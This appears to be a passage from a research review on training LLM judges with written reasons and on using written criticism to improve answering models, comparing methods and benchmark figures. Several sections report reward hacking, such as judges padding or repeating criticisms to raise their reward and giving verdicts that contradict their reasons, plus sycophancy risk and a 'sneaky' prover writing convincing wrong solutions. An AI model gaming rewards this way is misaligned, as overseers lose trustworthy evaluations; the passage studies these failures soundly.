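The Qwen team trained two sizes of judge on HelpSteer3, once with verdict-only reward and once with the product. They tested the judges on RM-Bench, which includes answers with deliberately planted errors, and JudgeBench, which has hard questions on knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and code. The scores are the percentage of right verdicts:

| Judge | Reward | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
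|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 14 billion parameters | Verdict only | 83.6 | 70.0 |
| Qwen3, 14 billion parameters | Product | 86.7 | 79.1 |
| Qwen3, 30 billion parameters | Verdict only | 84.9 | 75.7 |
| Qwen3, 30 billion parameters | Product | 87.1 | 82.0 |

In FeedbackQA, explaining before rating slightly lowered accuracy. Here all the judges give reasons first, so the comparison isolates the effect of rewarding the reasons. The labels in both tests depend mostly on whether an answer is correct, so the gains can't come from learning the annotators' tastes.

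JudgeBench is small, however. Its percentages are consistent with a set of 350 pairs, which would mean the larger judge got 22 more verdicts right. The judge's code score rose from 76.2 to 95.2, which the Qwen team takes as a sign that it had learned to check code properly. But those percentages are consistent with a set of just 42 pairs, which would mean it got eight more right. On RM-Bench, its code score rose by only 3.1 points.

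Training with the product rule raised rationale consistency on HelpSteer3 from 0.2505 to 0.3718, while verdict-only training lowered it. The product-rule score is close to the best existing models' score of about 0.4, although those models had not trained on checklists from the same dataset. On creative writing, which was new to the judge and came from other annotators, the product rule raised the score only from 0.2385 to 0.2526. Verdict-only training lowered the score by much more than this, so most of the product rule's advantage on creative writing came from preventing a decline.

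The Qwen team used a Qwen model to compute the reward and DeepSeek-R1 for these tests, so the judge probably didn't just learn the quirks of one matching model. But the judge may have learned the style of the checklists. GPT-5 kept only faults in the HelpSteer3 checklists, so praise could rarely earn a reward. One-sided praise almost disappeared, making up 0.05% of the judge's reasons. Readers may well find a list of specific faults more useful, but part of the rise in consistency could come from writing every reason as a fault.

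The Qwen team also tried rewarding the reasons alone. The judge then gave verdicts that contradicted its reasons, as in the hike assessment that lists B's faults and chooses B. The paper doesn't report how often this happened. These contradictions suggest that a judge can learn to write the reasons people give without using them to decide. Multiplying by the verdict score penalizes the visible contradictions, but a judge that picked an answer because it was longer and then listed the other's faults could still earn full reward.

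### RM-NLHF without some of its parts

Wang and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter judge with RM-NLHF and tested it on seven sets of comparisons. They then changed one part of the method at a time. The paper prints the full version's average as 0.6481, but its seven scores average 0.634. The table uses the recomputed figure, in percent:

| Version | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Full method | 63.4 |
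| No reward for reasons | 61.6 |
| Reward for reasons even when the verdict is wrong | 62.8 |
| Predictor also trained on data without human critiques | 63.3 |

Rewarding reasons improved all seven scores, by 0.4 to 3.2 points. The printed average makes the overall gain look almost twice as large as it was.

The correction matters more for the other two comparisons. Wang and colleagues rewarded reasons only when the verdict was right, because critiques with a wrong verdict are almost always flawed. They report a substantial fall in accuracy when they removed this restriction, but the fall was 0.6 points, and two of the seven scores rose slightly. Their training curves support the restriction better than the accuracy figures do, because without it the model's reasons stopped improving in the later stages of training.

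The last row covers the model that predicts a critique's quality when there is no human critique to compare it with. Wang and colleagues conclude that training this model on HelpSteer3 alone works better than adding other data. With the correct average, the difference is about a tenth of a point.

### Predicting the reward where people gave no reasons

Only 36,255 of the 164,062 comparisons in Wang and colleagues' training data had human critiques. For the rest, they built a predictor called MetaRM, a copy of the judge whose final layer outputs a single number. It takes the question, both answers and the judge's critique as input, and learns to predict the reward the critique would get under the RM-NLHF rule. On a comparison without a human critique, a correct verdict gets a reward of 1 or the predicted reward, whichever is larger.

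The judge's style changes during training, so a predictor trained on its early critiques becomes less accurate. Wang and colleagues therefore update the predictor at every step. They first correct it using the examples with human critiques, then use it to score the rest.

They tested this on HelpSteer3 by keeping the human critiques for half of the data and ignoring them for the other half. The table shows average accuracy on the same seven tests for two judges, depending on how they rewarded the second half:

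| Reward on the half without critiques | Qwen, 7 billion | Llama, 8 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict only | 53.5 | 61.7 |
| Verdict plus a fixed predictor | 54.9 | 62.7 |
| Verdict plus an updated predictor | 55.5 | 63.6 |
| Updated predictor alone | 55.8 | 61.4 |

Using the updated predictor worked about as well as using the human critiques for all the data. Relying on the predictor without checking the verdict was slightly better for one judge and clearly worse for the other, whose score on RewardBench 2, one of the seven tests, fell from 52.0 to 35.6.

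Rewarding reasons on one half of the data and only verdicts on the other half worked worse than ignoring reasons. Wang and colleagues attribute this to conflicting rewards. The judge may learn to avoid empty praise on one half while the other half continues to reinforce it. This is a more likely cause than the different sizes of the rewards, since GRPO compares each output only with others for the same input.

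Scoring the reasons makes training slower. When the scoring ran in parallel with the judge's text generation, each training step took 26% longer for the 7-billion-parameter judge and 17% longer for a 32-billion-parameter one. Calling GPT-5 mini also costs money.

### Key points for unlabeled data

A predicted reward indicates that the judge's critique was poor, but not what was wrong with it. Li and colleagues wanted to keep that information, so EnGRICH trains a model to write the key points for any pair of answers. They had 12,000 comparisons with human critiques, all from HelpSteer3, and 48,000 with only a verdict.

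Qwen3.7-Max, a large model from Alibaba, first turned the human critiques into key points. The key-point writer then learned to produce them from the question and answers alone. A separate checker learned to compare a critique with the key points, and after that it was not trained further.

The writer keeps learning while the judge trains. For each comparison, it proposes several lists of key points, and the checker uses each list to score the same eight critiques by the judge. A list gets a higher reward if it scores critiques with correct verdicts above those with wrong ones. Where a human critique exists, the list must also rank the critiques in the same order as the human points do. For the other 48,000 comparisons, the writer learns only from the verdicts.

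When all eight verdicts are wrong, EnGRICH also uses the key points as hints. It picks one of the failed critiques at random and shows the judge which points that critique missed or misstated. The judge tries again without being told the right verdict. If it succeeds, the new assessment replaces the failed one. If the new assessment has a q of 0.8, for example, its reward is 1.4, which is 1.225 above the new group average, while the seven remaining failures are each 0.175 below it. EnGRICH then trains the judge to produce the successful assessment without the hints.

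A successful second attempt doesn't prove that the hints helped, because there are only two possible verdicts and changing a wrong one always corrects it. Li and colleagues acknowledge that success confirms the verdict and the format but not the quality of the evidence.

They compared EnGRICH with other methods on two judges. The scores are averages over seven tests, some of which Wang and colleagues also used:

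| Training method | Qwen3, 4 billion | Gemma 3, 12 billion |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62.91 | 63.10 |
| Copying the human critiques | 61.41 | 65.20 |
| Verdict only | 65.93 | 67.44 |
| Product rule | 65.86 | 66.60 |
| RM-NLHF | 66.25 | 67.21 |
| EnGRICH | 69.22 | 70.32 |

EnGRICH scored highest on every test with both judges. Training a judge to copy the human critiques word for word worked less well than rewarding correct verdicts, and it made the smaller judge worse.

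The comparison disadvantages the product rule, which needs a human critique for every example and so used only the 12,000 examples that had one. It still nearly matched verdict-only training, which used five times as much data. RM-NLHF used all 60,000 examples, and its advantage over verdict-only training almost disappeared. This isn't an exact replication, because RM-NLHF had a third as many human critiques as in its original study and the judges were different. Li and colleagues also had more reason to tune their own method than the others. The published tables don't show how much scores vary between repeated training runs, so differences of less than a point are hard to interpret.

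They then removed parts of EnGRICH. These averages come from the seven published scores for each version:

| Version | Qwen3, 4 billion | Gemma 3, 12 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 69.2 | 70.3 |
| No second attempt after eight failures | 68.3 | 69.3 |
| No reward for reasons | 66.9 | 68.2 |
| Key points used only where human critiques exist | 67.2 | 67.4 |
| Key-point writer frozen after learning from people | 66.2 | 66.7 |

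Adding only the reward for reasons to verdict-only training improved the smaller judge by 2.3 points and the larger one by 1.9. Adding only the second attempts improved them by 1.0 and 0.7. The two gains roughly add up to the full improvement, so the two additions seem to address different problems.

With key points used only on the 12,000 human-critiqued examples, the larger judge did no better than with verdict-only training, though the smaller one improved by about a point. This partly supports Wang and colleagues' finding that mixing the two kinds of reward works badly.

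The frozen writer did even worse with both judges. It had learned from all 12,000 human critiques, but the judges it trained were about as accurate as the verdict-only ones. Most of the benefit appeared only when the writer continued to learn, and for four fifths of the data it learned from verdicts alone. EnGRICH therefore depends heavily on verdict labels to make a small number of human reasons useful on the rest of the data. The human reasons also help. As Li and colleagues increased the number of human critiques from none to 12,000, the judge became more accurate and wrote better critiques.

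### Reasons written by a model

Lai and colleagues' method, R-Align, deals with the shortage by using reference reasons from Gemini 3 Pro for training as well as testing. Gemini wrote most of these to justify a known verdict. The reward is 1 if the verdict is right and the judge has identified the decisive points in the reference, and 0 otherwise. As under the product rule, a right verdict with bad reasons gets no reward.

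Training can improve a judge's reasons a lot while barely improving its verdicts. On HelpSteer3, a 14-billion-parameter judge gave flawed reasons for 29.2% of its correct verdicts when trained with R-Align, compared with 46.9% when trained on verdicts only. Its verdict accuracy was 76.3% with R-Align and 75.5% with verdict-only training. An 8-billion-parameter judge gave flawed reasons for 34.6% of its correct verdicts with R-Align and 44.6% without it, while its accuracy was almost unchanged.

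Another model, GPT-OSS-120B, compared critiques with the references during training, and Gemini did so in the tests. Lai and colleagues had people repeat Gemini's checks on 53 critiques and found close agreement (an F1 of 0.90). This is evidence that Gemini can compare a critique with a reference, but it doesn't show that the reference is right.

A justification written for a known verdict is also a doubtful example for a judge to learn from. Lai and colleagues told Gemini to support the given verdict, and to cite tone, brevity or formatting if the answers didn't differ in substance. If the label is wrong or arbitrary, Gemini still produces a reason for it. The Qwen team advises against replacing human reasons with a model's because even the best models recover only about 40% of what people mention. Lai and colleagues accept that several lines of reasoning can be valid, but consider this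 a minor problem because strong models usually agree with Gemini's references. However, those models could share Gemini's blind spots.

### Higher scores and better reasons

A judge can earn a higher reward for its reasons without reasoning any better. Wang and colleagues first rewarded the share of human arguments that the judge recovered, with no penalty for extra ones. The judge learned to produce a huge number of criticisms, which raised its reward and lowered its accuracy on other tests. The F1 score was harder to exploit, but after long training the judge began to repeat the same criticism, and its reward for reasons rose while its verdicts got worse. Wang and colleagues then instructed the scoring model to check for repetition first.

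The product rule has a similar weakness in theory. Average precision penalizes a wrong reason only if a matching one comes after it, so a judge can add guesses to the end of its list without penalty. The Qwen team limited the number of reasons in its tests but not during training. EnGRICH checks only the listed key points, so it doesn't penalize false claims about anything else.

Tests that the reward didn't directly target are therefore more convincing. Li and colleagues had GPT-5.5 compare the judges' critiques with the human ones, using RM-NLHF's measure instead of their own. For the larger judge, 17.14% of correct verdicts came with unreliable critiques, compared with 25.81% without the reward for reasons. For the smaller judge, the figures were 28.09% and 34.17%. The critiques were about as long as those from the other methods. But the human critiques used in training and in this test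 all came from HelpSteer3, so the judge may partly have learned what its annotators tend to notice.

Wang and colleagues also tested whether a model could use the critiques to revise answers. They gave Gemini 2.5 Pro two answers and a critique, and told it to change only what the critique called for. On HumanEval+, a set of 164 programming problems, 87.20% of the revised answers were correct with critiques from the RM-NLHF judge and 82.32% with critiques from the verdict-only judge, a difference of eight problems. On 500 mathematics problems, the figures were 68.40% and 67.01%. The RM-NLHF judge chose the two answers in both conditions, so the differences should come from the critiques.

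This is evidence that the criticisms were more useful to a model that edits answers. None of these papers tests faithfulness or repeats FeedbackQA's test of whether explanations help people tell good answers from bad ones.

### Answering models trained with these judges

When a judge trains an answering model, its verdicts become the reward. RM-NLHF and EnGRICH have the judge compare several answers to the same question in a tournament, and an answer's final rank determines its reward. R-Align compares each answer with one from another model and gives a reward of +1 for a win and −1 otherwise. The answering model never receives the judge's reasons, so better reasons can help it only by improving the verdicts.

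The Qwen team trained a 30-billion-parameter model with each of its judges and tested the resulting models on Arena-Hard v2, where a language model compares answers to difficult requests. On hard prompts, the model scored 19.10 when trained with the verdict-only judge and 21.22 when trained with the product-rule judge, but the confidence intervals overlap. On creative writing, the scores were 62.00 and 69.08, a clear difference. The Qwen team suggests that creative writing requests often contain requirements, such as a word limit, that a verdict-only judge doesn't check carefully.

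Wang and colleagues compared answers from two 7-billion-parameter models, using four language models to choose the winners. On average, the model trained with the RM-NLHF judge won 52.33% of the comparisons and lost 39.41%. Its lead ranged from about 5 percentage points with Qwen3 Max to 23 with Gemini 3 Pro. Its answers were shorter, so the four language models' usual preference for long answers doesn't explain the result.

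These tests measure what other language models prefer. IFEval instead uses a program to check whether an answer follows instructions such as a required format. Li and colleagues started with a 4-billion-parameter model that scored 84.84 on IFEval. Training with the verdict-only judge lowered the score to 83.73, and training with the product-rule and RM-NLHF judges also lowered it. Training with the EnGRICH judge raised the score to 87.06.

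Lai and colleagues give the fullest picture of accuracy. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model with several judges and tested it on competition mathematics (AIME 2025), graduate-level science questions (GPQA), programming problems (LiveCodeBench) and Arena-Hard v2, among others. These are the results with the 14-billion-parameter judges:

| Judge used for training | AIME 2025 | GPQA | LiveCodeBench | Arena-Hard v2 |
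|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 67.6 | 60.9 | 50.8 | 26.5 |
| Judge without special training | 64.1 | 59.5 | 50.5 | 51.0 |
| Verdict-only judge | 64.8 | 57.1 | 50.1 | 55.9 |
| R-Align judge | 67.2 | 60.3 | 49.4 | 60.2 |

The first three tests have checkable answers, and no judge improved the model on any of them. The R-Align judge mostly prevented the losses in mathematics and science that came with the other judges. The large gains were on Arena-Hard and a similar test, where language models assess the answers. Across all eight tests, the model averaged 61.7 with the R-Align judge and 59.4 with the verdict-only judge. With the smaller judges, the averages were 59.7 and 57.6, although the model trained with R-Align followed precise instructions less well (26.9 against 30.3).

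Lai and colleagues also argue that the quality of a judge's reasons predicts how useful the judge will be for training. On HelpSteer3, the share of cases in which a judge got both the verdict and the reasons right correlated at 0.947 with the trained model's average score, while verdict accuracy correlated at only 0.366. These figures seem to cover seven judges, and the contrast depends largely on RRM-32B, the judge whose trained model collapsed. Without it, the correlations calculated from the other six judges' published scores are about 0.90 and 0.81. Checking a judge's reasons may still help to identify one that will fail badly, but a single failure is weak evidence for that.

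A judge can also improve answers without further training the answering model, by choosing the best of several attempts. Wang and colleagues tried this on HumanEval+ with a model that solved 77.13% of the problems in one attempt. Choosing among eight attempts, the RM-NLHF judge raised this to 85.98%, while the verdict-only judge lowered it to 75.00%. On the mathematics problems, accuracy rose from 62.92% to 67.60% with the RM-NLHF judge and to 65.99% with the verdict-only judge.

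## Using written criticism to improve the answering model

An answering model can read criticism of its answer and write a revised one, instead of learning only from a judge's rewards. The criticism can be a person's written reason or text from another model.

Suppose a model answers the question "Can students work in aged care?" by describing hygiene rules, and a reader objects that it hasn't said whether students may work there. The model then writes a second answer that addresses this. A developer can fine-tune the model on the question and the second answer, leaving out the first answer and the objection, because future users won't supply an objection and the model has to learn to give the better answer without one.

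### Training on revised answers

This loop goes back to *Training Language Models with Language Feedback* (2022), where Scheurer and colleagues applied it to summaries. People wrote criticisms of a model's summaries, and GPT-3 wrote many revisions in response to each one. The researchers kept the revision most similar to each criticism and fine-tuned GPT-3 on the revisions they kept. With only 100 criticisms, its summaries became roughly as good as human ones. However, the method needed a large model. In simpler tests, only models with 175 billion parameters revised text accurately.

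A follow-up, *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale* (2023), used about 5,000 pieces of human criticism. Fine-tuning on the revised summaries worked better than fine-tuning on summaries people wrote from scratch.

In this early work, the criticism helped to produce the revised text but was not included in the training data. Tayal and colleagues describe some later methods that keep the criticism in the model's input during training, so that the model also learns to respond to it.

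### HelpSteer3's feedback and edit models

Wang and colleagues at NVIDIA used written feedback both in training and when the model answered questions. For HelpSteer3, people wrote feedback on answers, and a separate group edited the answers to address it. The researchers fine-tuned one copy of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model to write feedback and another to make the edits.

After fine-tuning alone, the edit model returned about 30% of answers unchanged, even when the feedback described clear faults. Wang and colleagues suspect that it learned to copy because human editors keep most of an answer, so copying gets most of the words right. They fixed this with reinforcement learning, using a reward model that scored edits based on the feedback above both unchanged answers and edits based on the editor's own opinions.

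In the finished system, the feedback model writes ten assessments of an answer. The system discards any that call the answer perfectly helpful, and the edit model works from up to three of the others. The table shows results for answers by Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B, NVIDIA's own version of Llama. On both tests a language model compares answers, but AlpacaEval has easier requests than Arena Hard:

| System | AlpacaEval | Arena Hard |
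|---|---|---|
| Original answers | 57.6 | 85.0 |
| Feedback and edit models | 62.8 | 87.0 |
| The same, without reinforcement learning | 64.4 | 86.4 |
| Edit model trained without feedback | 67.4 | 84.5 |
| Original model criticizes and edits itself | 64.6 | 84.6 |

Comparing the third and fourth rows is the fairest test of the feedback, since neither edit model was trained with reinforcement learning. Feedback raised scores by 1.9 points on hard requests and lowered them by 3.0 points on easy ones. The 95% confidence intervals on Arena Hard extend about 1.5 points each way, so the gain is uncertain. Wang and colleagues conclude that feedback helps with demanding requests, such as real programming problems, but not with simple ones.

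The system did better with more computation. It scored 91.0 when it started from eight answers, used about 16 useful assessments of each, and chose the best edited answer. A newer model for choosing the answer raised this to 92.7, ahead of DeepSeek R1 at 92.3 and OpenAI's o1-preview at 90.4. That was a record in March 2025 but is now only of historical interest. Choosing the best of 16 unedited answers used about as much computation and scored 88.5, so the feedback and edits account for about 2.5 points of the improvement.

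People also compared the full system's answers with the original model's on 44 usable requests. They preferred the full system on 16 and the original model on 7, and found the answers about equal on 21. If the two were equally good, a split at least as uneven as 16 to 7 would occur about 9% of the time.

Wang and colleagues then fine-tuned models on the system's final answers so that the models could answer without feedback. Llama 3.3 70B rose from 62.4 to 88.8 on Arena Hard. But the Nemotron model, which was already much stronger, had drafted those answers, so Llama may mostly have learned from a better model. The Nemotron model's gain, from 85.0 to 88.4, is more informative, though it also includes the benefit of learning from the best of several answers.

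### Doing without the criticism

Song, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, used criticism in reinforcement learning to improve the answering model's first attempt. The answering model was Llama 3.1 8B. All the criticism came from Qwen3-235B, which has almost 30 times as many parameters, and none came from people.

Rewarding the model for both its first and its revised answer taught it to use criticism but didn't improve its first answers. Song and colleagues tried this on Knights and Knaves, puzzles about which characters are lying. After training with GRPO, the model solved 63.6% of the puzzles once it had read the criticism but only 35.2% at the first attempt. A model trained without criticism solved 37.3%.

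Song and colleagues propose two remedies. In self-distillation, the model writes a revised answer after reading the criticism, and training then changes the probability of that answer given the question alone. The size and direction of the change depend on:

advantage = reward of the revised answer − average reward of the first attempts

GRPO would normally compare the revised answers with each other. If all eight revised answers were right, each would have an advantage of 0 and the model would learn nothing. If they were instead compared with the first attempts, and two of those eight were right, each revised answer would have an advantage of 1 − 0.25 = 0.75. A revised answer that was still wrong would have an advantage of −0.25, so the model would also learn from failed revisions.

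Groups without any contrast are common when the criticism works well. If a share p of revised answers succeed, and each group has n of them:

chance of no contrast = pⁿ + (1 − p)ⁿ

If each revision has a 90% chance of success, independent of the others, all eight revisions in a group will succeed 43% of the time. At a 99% success rate, this rises to 92%, so the model would learn less from comparing revisions with each other as they become more reliable.

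Another difficulty is that the model wrote the revised answer after seeing the criticism, and might have been very unlikely to write it otherwise. The standard correction weights each answer by the ratio of its probabilities with and without the criticism. On competition mathematics, the average logarithm of this ratio was 142 for a whole answer, a factor of about 10⁶². Weights this extreme make training unstable. Song and colleagues left the correction out and accepted some bias, which worked better than keeping the weights and limiting their size.

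Their other remedy, feedback modeling, trains the model to predict the critic's text from the question and the model's own answer. This is ordinary fine-tuning on the criticism, alongside the usual rewards for right answers. Its main advantage is that the model can learn from wrong answers. On the Binary Matrix puzzle, the untrained model was right about once in a thousand attempts. At that rate, 99% of groups of eight attempts would contain no right answer, and the model would learn nothing from them through rewards alone, but the critic's text would still describe what went wrong in each attempt.

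The table shows the percentage of first attempts that were right. Both mathematics rows come from the same training set:

| Test | Before | GRPO | GRPO with revisions | Self-distillation | Feedback modeling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knights and Knaves | 5.8 | 37.3 | 35.2 | 80.2 | 88.0 |
| Binary Matrix | 0.1 | 12.5 | 95.0 | 97.6 | 97.8 |
| Shortest Path | 3.4 | 38.5 | 38.4 | 83.0 | 90.5 |
| MATH-500 | 37.6 | 52.6 | 52.3 | 54.8 | 56.7 |
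| AIME 2024 | 2.5 | 5.8 | 2.5 | 8.8 | 8.3 |

The gains are large on the puzzles, where the same program generated the training and test problems. They are much smaller in mathematics. On AIME 2024, the gain over GRPO is about one problem out of 30. On MATH-500, a different training set gave a bigger gain, from 55.8% with GRPO to 63.6% with feedback modeling. In creative writing, scored by a language model, self-distillation did better than feedback modeling.

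Binary Matrix is an exception to the claim that rewarding revisions does little to improve first attempts, since GRPO with revisions reached 95% there without either remedy. On Shortest Path, where the task is to find a route through a grid, ordinary GRPO got stuck answering that every grid had no route. Criticism helped the model stop doing this. If both GRPO versions ended up giving that answer every time, their nearly identical scores may be the share of grids with no route.

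A right answer can still come with poor reasoning. In one published example from Knights and Knaves, the revised answer correctly identifies all five characters, but none of its 14 steps shows how to tell who is lying. The steps mention truth tables, elimination and contradictions, then state the result. The reward depends only on the result, so self-distillation would make this empty reasoning more likely along with the right answer.

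Song and colleagues let the model criticize and revise its own answers for up to five rounds, and measured how often the final answer was right. Revision helped more with feedback modeling, and most of the improvement came in the first few rounds. This suggests that the predicted criticism was useful to the model, but the model might also have improved because it reread its answer. Song and colleagues report no direct score for the quality of the criticism, and a person might not find it accurate or helpful.

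### Several failed attempts at once

Most methods revise one answer at a time. *Bootstrapping Exploration with Group-Level Natural Language Feedback in Reinforcement Learning* (Huang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) introduces GOLF, a method in which the model reads all its failed attempts at a question, along with criticism of each, before it writes new ones. One attempt may contain a good idea that another lacks, and the model can learn more from several different mistakes than from one.

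If every original attempt failed, a successful revision replaces one of them. In a group of eight, this raises the average reward from 0 to 0.125, which gives the revision an advantage of 0.875 and each of the seven failures −0.125. Without the revision, every advantage would be zero and the model would learn nothing from the group. EnGRICH does much the same for groups in which every verdict failed. GOLF also trains the model to revise, so that later revisions are better.

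GOLF also used no human-written criticism. Qwen3-235B criticized answers to open-ended requests. In mathematics, the critic could see the correct answer. For requests with precise instructions, a program checked the answers, and its results were reworded as sentences to serve as feedback.

Huang and colleagues found that removing the criticism lowered scores by 18.9% on open-ended requests and 4.9% in mathematics, while removing the other attempts lowered them by 12.2% and 6.6%. In mathematics, the other failed attempts therefore helped slightly more than comments from a critic with access to the answer.

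On open-ended requests, GOLF's average score with Qwen3-8B was 69.3, compared with 67.0 for GRPO with rewards from pairwise comparisons. With Llama 3.1 8B, the printed averages are 50.2 for GOLF and 39.9 for GRPO, but this larger gain is doubtful. GOLF's average includes a length-adjusted AlpacaEval score of 69.67, well above its unadjusted score of 53.42. For every other version of Llama in the comparison, the adjusted score is lower than the unadjusted one. The paper's text puts GOLF's lead on this test at 12.7%, which implies a score of about 49. If 69.67 is a misprint for 49.67, GOLF's average falls to about 47.

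### Training the critic as well

A correct criticism can fail to improve an answer if the answering model can't use it. Singh, Sredharan and colleagues (2026), in *RL with Learnable Textual Feedback*, therefore reward a critic only when the revised answer is right. (This is a different group from the one that studied Ai2 Scholar QA.) Their system, Bi-NAC, trains the critic and the answering model together. Its training objective also accounts for how the answering model will adapt to the criticism, and without that part, accuracy on MATH-500 was 41.8% instead of 46.6%. Both are one-billion-parameter Llama models, and a model writes all the criticism.

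Singh and colleagues compare 46.6% with 36.6% for GRPO and 39.6% for what they call fixed feedback. The 39.6% matches the score of a method that gives the model a generic instruction, such as to think carefully and give a correct output, whatever its first answer was. It is therefore a poor guide to how well an untrained critic would have done.

Bi-NAC also keeps using its critic, so it gets two attempts at each problem while the model trained with GRPO gets one. Revision raised its accuracy by 11.4 points, so its first attempts were 35.2% accurate, slightly below GRPO. Bi-NAC's advantage over GRPO therefore comes from revision, whereas Song and colleagues' methods improved the first attempt.

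Unlike Song and colleagues, Singh and colleagues measured the quality of the criticism. A language model scored it from 1 to 5 for precision, relevance and how easy it was to act on. Bi-NAC's critic scored 4.2, and an untrained critic scored 2.1.

### Criticism based on what one person wanted

For many questions, a good answer depends on who is asking. Salemi and Zamani (2026), in *Learning from Natural Language Feedback for Personalized Question Answering*, used questions from people who had also described in detail what they wanted to know. Their method, VAC, shows this description to a feedback model during training but never to the answering model. The feedback model uses the description, which the person wrote before seeing any answer, to write its criticism.

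The answering model, Qwen 2.5 7B, reads the question and some of the person's earlier questions, then writes an answer. The feedback model criticizes the answer, the answering model revises it, and fine-tuning teaches the answering model to give the revised answer directly. To train the feedback model, Salemi and Zamani have it write 16 criticisms of each answer and fine-tune it on the one that leads to the best revision. They repeat the process three times, and most of the improvement comes in the first two rounds.

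A larger Qwen model scored the final answers by how well they covered the points each person had asked about. These are percentages of the maximum score:

| Method | Arts | Lifestyle | Society | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 31.3 | 45.8 | 47.7 | 41.6 |
| Question and earlier questions | 34.0 | 44.8 | 49.7 | 42.8 |
| Plan the answer first | 35.2 | 48.2 | 52.4 | 45.3 |
| Training on scores | 35.8 | 46.2 | 50.7 | 44.2 |
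| VAC | 34.5 | 52.9 | 53.3 | 46.9 |

The method trained on scores alone generates 16 answers to each question and learns from the one with the highest score. VAC, which uses text as well as the same score in training, beat it by 2.7 points on average but did worse on arts questions.

Two people also compared VAC's answers with those of the planning method on 100 questions. They preferred VAC's answers in 44% of cases and the planning method's in 23%, and called the rest ties. They didn't compare VAC with the method trained on scores, so the human judgements don't show whether text feedback was better than scores.

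An answer can score for covering a point even if what it says is false. In one published example, someone asked how to tell when turkey bone stock was done. The feedback model suggested adding times for different kinds of bone. The revised answer said that turkey bones take longer than beef bones, but gave six to eight hours for turkey and up to 12 for beef. VAC treats the revision as an improvement and trains the model to produce it.

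### Criticism compared with ratings

The comparison most relevant to human feedback is still Scheurer et al. (2023), which used both written criticism and human preferences between summaries. A model trained on both did better than one trained on either alone, and people preferred its summaries to human-written ones about half the time. However, the summarizing model was given the source text. A model that answers questions from memory may not know how to fix the fault a critic points out.

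Huang and colleagues provide a similar comparison for mathematics and instruction-following, with model-written or automatic feedback. These are the results for Qwen3-8B, in percent:

| Training | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | IFBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.97 | 19.60 | 27.00 |
| Copying revised answers | 42.08 | 27.50 | 34.33 |
| Copying criticism | 46.75 | 28.75 | 33.60 |
| Rewards only (GRPO) | 55.05 | 38.02 | 35.65 |
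| Rewards, with criticism of single answers | 55.49 | 37.86 | 36.33 |
| Rewards, with criticism and other attempts (GOLF) | 58.49 | 41.65 | 38.33 |

In mathematics, training on rewards alone did much better than fine-tuning on revised answers or criticism. Part of that gap may come from the training method, since GRPO keeps learning from the model's latest attempts while fine-tuning uses a fixed set of examples. Adding criticism of single answers to the rewards made almost no difference. Results improved only with GOLF, which also uses other attempts and trains the model to revise.

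Song and colleagues tested what written comments add to a bare verdict by replacing the critic's comments with a single sentence that called the previous answer correct or incorrect. Self-distillation worked clearly better with the full comments on both Knights and Knaves and MATH-500. The full comments also ended with a verdict, so the test compares a rating alone with a rating and a written reason, the choice that anyone collecting feedback like FeedbackQA's must make.

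However, some of those comments revealed the answer. In the published Shortest Path example, the critic listed every square on the route, and in a mathematics example it supplied the correct total. The smaller model was therefore partly learning solutions from a much larger one. Malaviya and colleagues told their annotators not to reveal the answer, and a reader who complains about a bad answer often doesn't know the right one, so ordinary written reasons would probably help less than these comments.

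Results with model-written criticism don't show what reasons written by people would add. Salemi and Zamani mention earlier research on mathematics and programming in which criticism from people improved models substantially and criticism from other models tended to help less, but models have become much better critics since then.

HelpSteer3 allows a rough test of whether feedback learned from people works better than a model's own. In two versions of the system, the original Nemotron model edited answers using feedback either from itself or from the model trained on human feedback. Arena Hard scores were 84.6 with its own feedback and 85.4 with the trained model's, a difference well within the margin of error. AlpacaEval scores were 64.6 and 66.2. Learning from people's criticism may have helped slightly, and it made the feedback much shorter. The larger gain on Arena Hard, from 85.4 to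 87.0, came from replacing the editor with one trained on human edits.

### When the criticism is wrong

A model that learns to act on criticism may also act on bad criticism. Tayal and colleagues warn of this, citing earlier research on sycophancy. None of the studies here tested it directly by giving a model deliberately wrong criticism and measuring how often the model changed a right answer to a wrong one.

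In Bi-NAC's results, 21.2% of answers changed from wrong to right between the first and second attempts, but accuracy rose by only 11.4 points. If both figures are shares of all the problems, about 9.8% of answers must have changed from right to wrong. The same calculation gives 10.4% with the generic instruction to think carefully, so bad criticism may not be the cause. The model may spoil right answers whenever it has to reconsider them.

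The training methods differ in how well they guard against such mistakes. Song and colleagues gave their critic only the problem and the attempt, without the correct answer, so some of its comments were probably wrong. In self-distillation, a comment that leads to a wrong revision does limited harm, because the revision gets no reward and training makes it less likely. Feedback modeling, by contrast, trains the model to predict every comment, right or wrong. GOLF reduces such mistakes in mathematics by giving the critic the correct answer.

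Open-ended questions usually have no correct answer to check against, so the reward comes from a judge model. If that model also writes the criticism, as in GOLF, it may reward revisions that repeat its mistakes.

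## Training the answering model to explain its own answers

Criticism can make a model's answers more accurate without teaching the model to justify them. The simplest way to teach both is to train on answers together with human-written explanations, as Camburu and colleagues did with e-SNLI in 2018. One version of their model chose a label for a pair of sentences and then explained its choice. It labeled 83.96% of the pairs correctly, almost the same as a model trained on labels alone (84.01%), but only about 35% of the explanations the researchers checked were correct.

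In another version, the model wrote the explanation first, and a second network chose the label from the explanation alone. With the better of two designs, about 64% of the explanations were correct, but label accuracy fell by about two points, to 81.7%. Accuracy had barely fallen when the model wrote the explanation after choosing the label.

In reinforcement learning, the reward has to encourage good explanations. *The Answer Lies Within* (2025) compares rewards for relation extraction, the task of identifying how two things mentioned in a text are connected. People rated the explanations higher when the reward took them into account than when it depended on accuracy alone. They rated 40 explanations for each combination of model, dataset and training stage.

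### Prover-verifier games

Rewarding a model only for correct answers can make its explanations worse. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a model from OpenAI's GPT-4 family on grade-school math problems and rewarded it for getting the final answer right. Its solutions grew longer as it solved each problem in several ways, and they eventually became largely unintelligible, though the answers were still right.

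The researchers wanted solutions to be legible, meaning easy for a reader to check. They set up a game between a prover, which writes solutions, and a verifier, a much smaller model that scores how convincing each solution is. The prover tries to convince the verifier with correct solutions when instructed to play the helpful role, and with wrong solutions when instructed to play the sneaky role.

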